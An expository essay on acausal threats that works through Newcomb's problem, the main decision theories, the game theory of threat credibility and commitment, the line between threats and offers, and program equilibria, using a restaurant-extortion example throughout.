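# Acausal threats with no human proposer and their credibility in Newcomb-style reasoning

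## Threats, Newcomb's problem and the main decision theories

In an acausal threat, one agent (the threatener) has a policy of harming another (the target) if the target refuses a demand. The target receives no message and learns of the policy by reasoning about the threatener, which may be out of reach or may not exist yet. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and especially from puzzles in which somebody predicts an agent's choice before the agent makes it.

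Suppose a man walks into a restaurant and tells the owner to pay him $500 a month or he will break her windows. She considers whether he means it and decides whether to pay. Now suppose he never walks in, but she knows that a man on her street wants money from restaurants, that he looks for an envelope by the back door on the first of each month, and that windows break where he finds none. She can work out the demand without hearing it, because a spoken threat would only tell her his policy, which she already knows.

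Now suppose the man hasn't come to town and may never come. The owner suspects that somebody like him will turn up in a few years, check the books to see which owners had set money aside for him, and break the windows of those who hadn't. Nobody is there to speak to her or watch her. The threat consists only of a policy the future man would follow, his prediction that owners will work it out in advance and save money because of it, which gives him a reason to have the policy, and the owner's inference that he would reason this way. That inference may not be sound. A threat is credible when the target has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out if she refuses, but by the time this man arrives, the owner has already either saved the money or not, and breaking her windows can't change that.

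A person who describes an acausal threat does not issue it. If a neighbour says that a man may come one day and threaten to break windows unless he is paid, the neighbour himself has no policy of breaking windows and wants no money. He is making a claim about how another agent would behave, and the claim may be false. Roko's basilisk, the best-known supposed acausal threat, is named after a forum user who described the threat but did not issue it.

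### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard model of a choice that somebody has already predicted. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969), where he imagined the predictor as perhaps a being from another planet. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with a good record has already studied you, prepared the opaque box and gone away. It put the million in that box if it expected you to take that box alone, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

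| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to decide is to ask what each choice would tell you about the box. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for either choice. The expected takings are then:

- opaque box only: R × 1,000,000
- both boxes: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000

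The expected payoff for taking both boxes simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000R is more than 1,001,000, or R is above 0.5005. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) goes through this calculation and gives expected payoffs of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both when the predictor is right 90% of the time.

So the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. An accuracy of 50.05% suffices because the million is so much larger than the thousand, and the threshold rises only to 55% if the larger prize is only ten times the smaller. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 60%, but Neal thinks he was wrong and that many people would take one.

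R has to be the right probability for you, given everything you know about yourself, rather than an average over other people. This matters a good deal once the predictor becomes a threatener. Neal describes a philosophy student whose predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy student. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can tell that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, and her choice adds no further evidence about it. Even someone who reasons from evidence should take both boxes in this case.

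The opposing argument, for taking both boxes, is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing you do now can move money into or out of the opaque box. If p is the probability that this box is full, taking it alone brings p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both brings $1,000 more, whatever p is. A columnist in Scientific American (1974) asked what one should choose knowing that people on the other side of the box can see whether it is full. If those people wish you well, they hope you take both boxes, whatever they see.

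One-boxers point out that they end up rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual reply, that Newcomb's problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. Neal sides with the two-boxers for any predictor that could exist today, but makes an exception for one that works by simulating a person's thoughts in full. If such a simulation would be conscious, the chooser can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it, so causal reasoning also leads her to take only one.

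### Four rules for choosing

The two arguments about the boxes correspond to two general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that, once learned of, would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells it to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two in matching notation, where U is the agent's utility, d an act and o whatever the agent has observed:

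- EDT: choose the d with the highest E(U | d, o)
- CDT: choose the d with the highest E(U | do(d), o)

EDT and CDT differ only in the "do". EDT uses E(U | d, o), the utility to expect on learning that one has done d, which includes anything d reveals about the past. CDT replaces d with do(d), which means imagining that someone outside the situation sets the act to d while everything the act doesn't cause stays the same. Only EDT therefore treats the act as evidence about the predictor's guess.

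Functional decision theory (FDT) comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, who wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. An FDT agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or somebody predicts it. Their illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one of them shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, though no signal passes between them. A good predictor holds something like a second calculator, namely a model of how the agent decides. The agent therefore treats "I take both and the box is full" as a near-impossibility and takes one box. In the notation of MacDermott and his co-authors, with r for a decision rule:

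- FDT: choose the r with the highest E(U | do(r))

In Newcomb's problem this gives the same answer as EDT, so Yudkowsky and Soares need another case to pull the two apart, and they use the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refrains, since smoking would be bad news about the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because a lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning and the link is a mere correlation. (The philosopher Ellery Eells found a way to make EDT agents smoke here, but on his version they take both of Newcomb's boxes as well.)

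Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the older relative of FDT. Wei Dai proposed it on the forum LessWrong; Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, pictured an agent as a program that receives an input and must return an output, and asked which output would have the best consequences across all the worlds in which that program might run. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before its observations came in, a policy being a rule that assigns an action to each situation the agent might find itself in. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts it in one formula. For each possible policy f, compute

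- UDT: EU(f) = the sum, over possible histories h, of M(f, h) × U(h)

where M(f, h) is the probability of history h if the agent follows f. Pick the f with the highest total, and on receiving input X, do f(X).

In Dai's example, a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose that Omega is always right and that the agent starts with $100. A policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100. The UDT agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when it can no longer win anything. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents refuse at that moment, although they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

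FDT and UDT both need an account of what would follow if a procedure had a different output from the one it actually has, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014) concede in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that no satisfactory account exists. The answer seems clear enough for exact copies, but it is unclear how far an agent should treat its own choice as settling the prediction when the predictor has a rough and partly mistaken picture of it, which is surely the more likely case.

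### Acts and policies

A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows how UDT and FDT differ from the other two theories. In the version that MacDermott and his co-authors use, the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that you will take just one box when you see the million there. You see the million and must decide whether to take one box or both.

When the agent can see $1,000,000 in one box, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only that box brings $1,000,000. A CDT agent therefore takes both. An EDT agent does too, because its choice gives it no new evidence about contents it can already see.

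We can also compare the policies by what they pay on average, judged before you look, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If your policy is to take one box when you see the million and both when you don't, you find the million 99 times in 100 and average $990,010. If your policy is always to take both, you find the million once in 100 times and average $11,000. An agent that chooses between policies picks the first one and, on seeing the million, leaves the $1,000 behind.

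The formula for FDT has no o in it, so the agent doesn't take its observation into account when it evaluates a rule. MacDermott and colleagues show that this explains FDT's answer here, rather than its unusual view of what depends on what, as in the calculator example. A version of CDT that also ignored the observation would take one box too.

Many philosophers think this is a mistake. *On Functional Decision Theory* calls taking both boxes the rational choice here, since it guarantees an extra $1,000, but grants that most people who choose rationally will leave with $1,000 while most of the others leave with a million. The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether to judge an agent's individual act or the policy it belongs to, and the payoffs can't settle that. Philosophers also still disagree about the underlying theories. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate on Newcomb's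 problem without a consensus, and defends CDT in every version. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also finds no consensus and proposes another theory.

Threats have the same structure as the transparent boxes, except that the predictor decides whether to impose a loss instead of whether to provide a gain. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has obtained the source code of a wealthy AI trading system and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has a computer virus that would cost the system and the researcher at least $150 million each, and which the system can stop only by paying $100 million. Being cautious, the researcher releases the virus only when sure that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the system less than refusing, so a CDT system would pay, and the researcher therefore releases the virus.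 A system with a policy of refusing never faces the virus. The researcher does send a demand, but decides whether to release the virus solely by reading the code, before sending any message.

### Commitment

A CDT agent can see in advance that a policy is good, but fail to follow it when the time comes because another act then looks better. Commitment is of interest because it fixes the agent's later action, so that the agent carries it out even when doing so would leave it worse off.

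An agent can gain by giving up options when someone else is responding to the options she has. Otherwise, she could just ignore any option she didn't want. In Newcomb's problem, the mere availability of the second box changes what the predictor expects and therefore what it puts in the first. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent a binding promise to take only one box, which would come into force before the prediction. She would eagerly accept. With a 99% accurate predictor, she expects $11,000 if she stays free and $990,000 if she binds herself, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to lose the ability to take the second box. The same agent would turn down a binding promise not to smoke in the lesion case, because it wouldn't change her chances of cancer.

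This offers a way to reconcile the camps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but irrational to actually take one box. From the other side, the forum essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the recommendations of theories like UDT as "cooperating with your past self", which makes them look more like keeping one's word than a rival account of choice. If that is right, a fair part of the dispute is about whether "rational" should describe the act itself or the disposition or commitment behind it.

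The disagreement can't be entirely verbal, however, because commitment in the causal sense has to come early enough. Soares and Fallenstein alter their blackmail story so that the system gets a chance to rewrite itself into one that refuses to pay only after the researcher has copied its original code. A UDT system rewrites itself, reasoning that the copy, being the same program, will make the same decision, and that the researcher will foresee this and leave the virus unused. A CDT system reasons that nothing it does now can affect a copy the researcher already holds. If the copy's behaviour is going to bring on the blackmail anyway, being unable to pay would only make things worse, and on some ways of modelling the case the system would give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An agent that reasons causally can therefore protect itself against predictors who have yet to examine it, but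 it sees no benefit in a new commitment once a predictor has what it needs to model the agent.

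## The payoffs of a threat and when it is worth making

Suppose the man who extorts money from restaurants has raised his terms. He now wants $1,000 from the owner, and if he doesn't get it he will burn her restaurant down. Four amounts describe their situation:

- c, what complying costs the target: $1,000
- h, the harm that the punishment does to the target: $1,000,000
- g, what the threatener gains if the target complies: $1,000
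- k, what punishing costs the threatener: $100, for petrol and trouble

We measure all four from the default, which is what would have happened if he had never taken her response into account. Here c equals g because the money passes from her to him, but a threatener may also want something that would harm the target a great deal and benefit him only a little.

His policy is either to adopt the threat, committing himself to burn the restaurant down if she refuses, or not to adopt it. Her policy is either to comply with such a threat or to refuse. Each cell of the table gives his payoff and then hers.

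| | Target would comply | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener adopts the threat | g, −c (+$1,000, −$1,000) | −k, −h (−$100, −$1,000,000) |
| Threatener makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two of the four outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. In the first, he threatens and she complies. He would lose $1,000 by dropping the threat, and she would lose a further $999,000 by refusing. In the second, he makes no threat and she would refuse one. Threatening her would cost him $100, and she would gain nothing by becoming compliant because there is no threat. Which outcome they reach depends on who commits to what, and when.

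The owner's position is weaker than this suggests. If the threatener makes his threat, she does better by complying, and if he doesn't, her policy makes no difference to her. So if she takes his policy as given, refusing is never better than complying, and she may lose the restaurant by it. A policy of refusing can help her only if he chose his policy with hers in mind.

The table also assumes that she pays only when the threat is real. If she has to infer the threat, she may get it wrong and save $1,000 for a man who never comes. She would then lose the use of the money for nothing, so when there is no threat, she does better by refusing.

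### How likely compliance has to be

The threatener will often be unsure what the target would do. Let q be the chance that she complies. The threat then brings him q × g − (1 − q) × k on average, and making no threat brings him nothing. So the threat pays only if q × g is more than (1 − q) × k, which rearranges to:

q > k / (g + k)

With the figures above, that is 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%. Suppose he applies the policy to 1,000 owners. If 91 of them comply, he collects $91,000 and spends $90,900 on burning down the other 909 restaurants, for a profit of $100. If only 90 comply, he loses $1,000.

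If p is the probability that he would punish a refusal, the target's expected loss from refusing is p × h, so she is better off complying when p is more than c / h. For the owner, that threshold is one in a thousand. This assumes that he never punishes anyone who complies. If he sometimes does, the difference between her chance of punishment if she refuses and her chance if she complies must exceed c / h. If the two chances are equal, the threat gives her no reason to comply.

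Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, derived equivalent conditions for both sides. The economist Daniel Ellsberg was working on similar thresholds at the time. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he asked how sure the Soviet Union would have to be of an American nuclear attack before it preferred to attack first, and called that probability the "critical risk". He treated every payoff as somebody's estimate, and described his framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". The same caution applies here. For instance, *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that c may be well above the sum the threatener asks for, since giving in can encourage others to make threats.

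The harm h doesn't appear in the threatener's threshold. If he could threaten ten times the damage for the same $100, he would still need a 9.1% chance of compliance, but the owner would have reason to pay if she thought there was a one in ten thousand chance that he meant it. Schelling concluded that a threat can't be too large to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe. A successful threat costs the threatener nothing because he doesn't have to carry it out.

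Failed threats cost the man something, and Schelling showed how a threatener can reduce that cost by threatening a chance of punishment instead of a certainty. Suppose the man commits to burning down a refuser's restaurant with a probability of 1 in 500. Refusing now costs the owner $2,000 on average, which is still more than the $1,000 the man wants. Each refusal costs the man only 20 cents on average, so the share of owners who must comply for the threat to be worth making falls from 9.1% to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. This assumes that the smaller threat fails no more often than the larger one, an assumption Schelling himself called "somewhat special". Some owners who would pay to avoid certain ruin would surely refuse if the risk were only 1 in 500.

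A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener at least as much as the target. Schelling argued this against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who thought the target had to be hurt more. A driver can threaten to ram an old car with a new one, and the threat will work if the other driver believes it. The table supports Schelling's view, since threat and compliance are stable only if g is above zero and h is above c, but h needn't be larger than k. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists much greater harm to the target among its rough conditions for extortion to work well. I don't think these conflict, because neither a large h nor a small k is strictly necessary, but a large h reduces how much the target has to believe the threat, and a small k reduces how often the threatener has to succeed.

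In the essay's example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob. She has a button that would destroy his $10,000 at a cost of $500 to her, so she needs a 33% chance that he will pay to make the threat worthwhile. If Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, then k, her cost of carrying out the threat, rises to $2,500 and she needs a 71% chance. Bob would then lose $11,000 if he refused and she carried out the threat, so his button deters Alice but also gives him slightly more reason to pay if she isn't deterred.

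### Why the punishment is not credible without commitment

In the table, a threatener who adopts the threat is certain to carry it out. Suppose instead that he can't commit himself. He makes his demand, she answers, and he then decides whether to burn the restaurant down. If she has refused, a fire would cost him $100 and wouldn't get him the $1,000, so he leaves the restaurant alone. She can see this in advance and refuses. He can see that she will, so he has nothing to gain from making the demand.

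Schelling's definition of a threat requires that the threatener would plainly prefer not to carry it out when the time comes. If he would want to carry it out anyway, Schelling calls his statement a warning. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, whereas telling him that you will shoot is normally a threat. Schelling adds that an announcement is also in effect a warning if the speaker has already committed himself, because it merely reports what he now has reason to do. An acausal threatener who really had bound himself would be in this position, except that the target would have to infer the warning.

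In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten turned the argument about credibility into a formal test that game theorists now call subgame perfection. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onwards. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' policies are also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach.

The man could also bluff, making the demand but doing nothing if the owner refuses. Bluffing earns him $1,000 if she complies, just as the real threat does, and saves him $100 if she refuses. Yet the real threat combined with compliance is still a Nash equilibrium, because he never has to buy the petrol as long as she pays, so being willing to burn the restaurant down costs him nothing. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because burning the restaurant down isn't his best move once she has refused.

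A table of policies does not show this problem because it leaves out the order of moves. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) describes John von Neumann's argument that any game could be reduced to such a table. He credits Schelling with helping to bring game theorists back to games that unfold over time. Selten remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised questions about commitment which the usual approach to cooperative games assumed away.

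Some threats are credible even under subgame perfection. Myerson describes two people who play two games in a row. In the first, betraying a friendly partner gains a player 20. In the second, they get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive, and each does best by matching the other. Each can threaten to be aggressive in the second game if the other betrays them in the first. The threat is credible without any commitment because a player who expects aggression does best to be aggressive too. It deters betrayal because a betrayer would gain 20 now but lose 30 later. The arsonist has no second game of this kind with the owner, although he might have other reasons to punish her, such as his reputation with other owners.

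Ellsberg focused on the problem in a lecture in Boston in March 1959. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept a refusal or punish it. Punishing usually harms the threatener or is irrational, so he has to make it plausible that he would do it. He can bind himself to punish, put up something he would forfeit if he didn't, or leave the victim unsure that he is rational.

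A bank robbery from December 1958, retold by Tim Harford in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), shows that a threat may need little plausibility to work. An old woman put a glass of clear liquid on the counter and handed the teller a note saying it was acid and she would throw it at him unless he filled her bag. A quick-thinking teller might have reasoned that if he refused, her best move would be to pick up the glass and leave, since throwing it could only get her a longer sentence. He gave her the money. When the police arrested her at a later robbery, the glass held tap water.

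I don't think the teller made a mistake, even though the argument for refusing was sound as far as it went. The money wasn't his, so he lost almost nothing by complying, and his threshold c / h was close to zero. A slight doubt about whether an old woman robbing a bank would act sensibly was enough to justify complying. The restaurant owner has more to lose by complying, but for her a doubt of one in a thousand would be enough. Subgame perfection shows that a rational threatener with these payoffs won't punish. That is reassuring only if the target is nearly certain she faces such a threatener.

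The target of a threat may have little evidence about whether it would be carried out. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* observes that keeping four promises gives others some reason to trust the fifth, but four successful threats don't provide similar evidence, because the threatener never had to carry them out. A threatener who doesn't exist yet has no record of either promises or threats.

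### Threats and offers

Suppose the restaurant catches fire by accident, and a man with a private fire engine offers to put it out for $1,000. The owner can pay $1,000 or lose $1,000,000, which is the same choice the arsonist gave her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade. In both cases, the two sides can agree on a price that leaves them better off than the worst outcome would.

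The two cases differ in their default outcome. Without the arsonist, the owner would have kept both her restaurant and her money, so he leaves her worse off whatever she does. Without the man with the fire engine, she would have lost the restaurant, so he gives her a chance to be better off. An agent that wants to refuse threats but accept good offers therefore has to know the default outcome, which it can't work out from the payoffs of paying and refusing.

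The forum post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* centers on why the default should affect what the target does, given that it is no longer available once somebody has made a demand. Yet if the target ignores the default, an arsonist who spares her restaurant looks just like a benefactor. The post suggests that "blackmail" may be our name for situations in which our minds have already told us not to cooperate. If so, the advice not to give in to blackmail leaves the hard part, deciding what counts as blackmail, to intuition.

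One commenter offered a case that is hard to classify. A child is drowning in a pond, you can't swim, and the only other person nearby is a stranger who says he will pull the child out only if you pay him $1,000.

| Default | If you pay | If you refuse | The demand is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger walks past | You lose $1,000 and the child lives instead of dying | Nothing changes | An offer |
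| The stranger rescues the child for nothing | You lose $1,000 and nothing else changes | The child dies instead of living | A threat |

The stranger makes the same demand in both rows and will do the same things in response to your answer. He is selling a rescue if we compare his conduct with doing nothing, but threatening to let a child die if we compare it with what a decent person would do.

Commenters proposed several ways to define the default. Some defined it as what the other party ought to do, which explains why the stranger seems like an extortionist. On this view, selling food to a starving family is extortion if you ought to give it to them. But the parties to a dispute often disagree about who owes what. When firefighters strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public, and we can't tell which is making a threat until we settle what the firefighters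 and the city owe each other.

Another commenter proposed asking what the other party would do if he didn't think of you as someone who responds to incentives. This test is close to the definition of the default used here, and it makes the answer depend on the stranger's character. If he would have jumped in anyway, he is threatening you, but if he doesn't care about children at all, he is making you an offer. This is odd because it makes the kinder man the extortionist. The test also requires you to know how he would behave in a hypothetical situation, and a critic in the thread objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" isn't well defined enough for him to imagine.

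The proposal also seems to reward people for becoming cruel. Suppose the arsonist trains himself to enjoy fires so much that he would burn the restaurant down for fun. He can then say that the fire is the default and that he is offering to give up his pleasure for $1,000. The reply in the thread was that he would never have changed himself if he hadn't expected people to respond to incentives. We therefore have to base the default on what he would have done before the change, and relative to that default he is still making a threat.

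An arsonist who had always loved fires would benefit from burning the restaurant down, so he wouldn't need any commitment to be believed. Schelling would say that he was giving a warning. By the incentive test he would be making an offer, though most people would still call it extortion. The ordinary arsonist has no wish to burn the restaurant down for its own sake. That makes his demand a threat by this test, and it also gives the owner reason to doubt that he would carry it out.

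The distinction is still useful despite these disagreements. The man who may come in a few years and punish owners for not saving money is making a threat on any of these defaults, provided that he wouldn't otherwise want to harm them, because he would leave their restaurants alone if he did nothing, behaved decently or ignored their incentives. A man who planned to share a fortune with the owners who had saved for him and give nothing to the rest would be harder to classify. He is making an offer if he would otherwise have kept the fortune, but he is threatening to withhold it if he would otherwise have shared it with everyone.

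## How a threat can arise without a message

When the man walks into the restaurant and demands $1,000, the owner learns that he exists, what he wants and what he will do if he doesn't get it. He can then watch how she responds. If he never speaks to her, she has to infer that a threatener like him is likely and that he would make this demand rather than some other, and he has to predict how she will respond to that inference.

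The man and the owner each have to predict what the other will think. The man's policy earns him money only if owners save because of it, so he has to predict whether an owner will think of him and guess what he wants. An owner who has never thought about future arsonists won't save for one, however ruthless he is. An owner who does think of him has a reason to save only if she expects him to have made that prediction. If she thinks he would expect nothing from owners, she has little reason to believe he would punish them for saving nothing.

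### Where the threatener is

A man who comes later can read the owner's books and see whether she saved the money, so he doesn't have to predict it. He still has to work out why she saved it, because if she put $1,000 aside for a new oven, she wasn't responding to him. The owner can't check what he does in the same way, because he comes later.

Two agents with no causal contact can't check anything about each other. The forum essay *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch on a friendly example, in which one civilization makes paperclips because a distant one finds them beautiful, and the distant one gives some animals happy lives in return. This trade would become a threat if the distant civilization made animals suffer when it predicted that the first was making no paperclips. It would have to rely on that prediction because it could never see whether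 the paperclips existed. It could also only harm things within its own reach that the first civilization cares about. If the first civilization doesn't care what happens so far away, the threat has no force.

A threatener that simulates its target may be able to affect her more directly. If she might be a conscious simulation, it may be able to punish her as soon as she refuses.

Neal calculates the effect of this doubt in Newcomb's problem. He gives the chooser an even chance of being the simulation and assumes that a simulated person would want the real one to do well. Taking one box then costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated, so it causes an average gain of $499,500. For the restaurant owner, the doubt could support either refusing or complying. If the man runs the simulation to decide whether to threaten her, a simulated refusal may cause him to leave the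 real restaurant alone. If he runs it to punish refusals, she has a reason to comply. Neal sets aside the possibility that the whole scenario is simulated, with no real participant, though he concedes that this would be a serious worry in practice.

### How accurately a threatener can predict

Neal argues that Newcomb's problem doesn't need science fiction if the predictor only has to be fairly accurate. The predictor could sort people into categories and go by what each category usually does. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor predicts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group, it correctly predicts 77% of the one-boxers and 77% of the two-boxers. This is far above the 50.05% accuracy at which the two arguments about the boxes begin to conflict.

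People often don't do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case, so Neal's predictor has to collect its data by tricking a sample of people into thinking they face the real problem. Neal also looks at a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They found afterwards that a simple rule based on their 40 subjects' earlier answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

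A threatener can use categories too. Suppose 1,000 owners fall into Neal's two groups, and 5% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller would pay. If the man threatens everyone, 150 owners pay and he burns down 850 restaurants, for a profit of $65,000. If he threatens only the smaller group, 110 pay and he burns down 90 restaurants, for a profit of $101,000. He needs only a rough idea of which sort of owner tends to pay, not insight into any particular owner.

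Even if an owner in the smaller group has privately resolved to refuse, he threatens her because she belongs to that group. Her resolve can deter him only if he can detect it, or if enough owners like her resolve the same thing.

An owner's knowledge of herself also affects how much she should trust the prediction. Neal considers a predictor that is right 70% of the time overall but ignores a trait that a fifth of people have. On his assumptions, someone who knows she has the trait should give the predictor only a 56% chance of being right about her. An owner who has spent months reading about acausal threats is probably in a small minority of this kind.

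Neal thinks a predictor with near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, would have to simulate the person's thoughts and surroundings in detail, because her choice might depend on whether some memory surfaces or her pencil breaks during a calculation. Present technology is far from able to do this, and according to current physics a perfect simulation is impossible even in principle. Neal suspects that a good simulation is possible in principle, but that for some people it would still have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original. He thinks an AI on an ordinary digital computer would be far easier to predict. Someone could copy its state, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and see what it chooses before the original has chosen.

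### When each side models the other

In Newcomb's problem only the predictor has to predict anyone, but in an acausal threat both sides do. Suppose the man decides what to do by simulating the owner, and she decides by simulating him. His simulation of her then contains a simulation of him, which contains another simulation of her, and so on forever, so neither of them reaches a decision. If she instead refuses without considering him, his simulation of her ends at once and there is no regress.

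Game theorists study this problem with program games, in which each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. Kovarik (2024) observes that such situations look related to Newcomb's problem but differ in the details and raise new issues. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Tennenholtz with developing it formally in 2004.

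The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, an AI safety researcher, describes a version in which two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other $3. Each does better by taking the dollar, whatever the other does, so both get $1 when they could have had $3.

Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other player's program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both get $3. If one player switches to any other program, the original program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither wants to switch. The program avoids the regress because it only compares the text of the two programs, without predicting what the other would do.

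Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, so long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the others did their worst (as stated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

We can apply this to the arsonist. Let him choose whether to burn the restaurant down while the owner chooses whether to pay. If he does his worst, she loses $1,000,000. If she does her worst, which is to keep her money, he can stay at home and lose nothing. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which she pays $1,000 and he leaves the restaurant alone. They could reach it with a single program that has instructions for both roles:

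- If the other program is an exact copy of this one, the owner pays and the man does nothing.
- If it isn't, the owner keeps her money and the man burns down the restaurant.

Neither gains by submitting anything else, since she would lose the restaurant and he would get no money. His program would burn the restaurant down even though doing so costs him $100, so submitting it amounts to a commitment. But the theorem equally allows an equilibrium in which she keeps her money and he does nothing. Extortion is therefore one possible result when the two sides can read each other's programs, and the theorem doesn't determine which result to expect.

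The exact-copy program is also fragile. Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break it, as would rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two people who talk beforehand can agree on the text, but people who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, are unlikely to write the same one. Looser checks of the text can be fooled. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched their opponents for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

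### Simulations that stop and proofs that don't need them

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a more robust program that cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move.

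Suppose the small probability is 5%. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 5% chance of cooperating without starting another. Eventually one does, and each program above it in the chain copies the cooperation, up to the real players. The chain contains 19 simulations on average but reaches 100 or more about 0.6% of the time, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long run times as a weakness. Anyone who submits a program that always defects gets $1.15 on average instead of $3, because the simulating program cooperates with a defector only 5% of the time.

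With more than two players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. If each program simulates two others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and ten levels down there are more than 600. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations can go. These programs can sustain nearly everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. They also prove that no programs that work by simulation can sustain everything the theorem allows without a shared sequence. A target who has to consider several possible threateners is in a game with more than two players, and it is hard to see how agents who have never been in contact would share a source of random numbers.

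Another approach replaces simulation with proof. A program of this kind cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. This sounds as if it should lead to the same regress, since each program is waiting for the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem prevents it:

1. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If X has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so X will be true.
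3. Anyone can establish step 2 by reading the programs, so "if X is provable, then X is true" is itself provable.
4. According to Löb's theorem, whenever that is provable for a statement, the statement is provable too.
5. X therefore has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues built agents on this principle in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their agents can cooperate without identical code, and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Critch expects agents without causal contact to rely mostly on arguments or proofs about each other, because nested simulations use far more computing power. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation partly for this reason, since a program can run a network without understanding it.

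A threat also requires a more complicated proof than the prisoner's dilemma does. The owner has to prove that the man will burn the restaurant down if she refuses and leave it alone if she pays, even though she will only do one or the other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes a program closer to what she needs, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. But that is only half of what she has to prove, because it leaves out what happens if she refuses.

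### A person and a machine that nobody has built

Program games assume that each side can read the other's source code, but people don't have source code. Oesterheld remarks that he may have a vague model of how another person's brain works, but he can't run that person. A machine that nobody has built has no source code to read either. A future machine might learn a great deal about the owner from her records, but she can't examine the machine or agree with it beforehand on what program to use.

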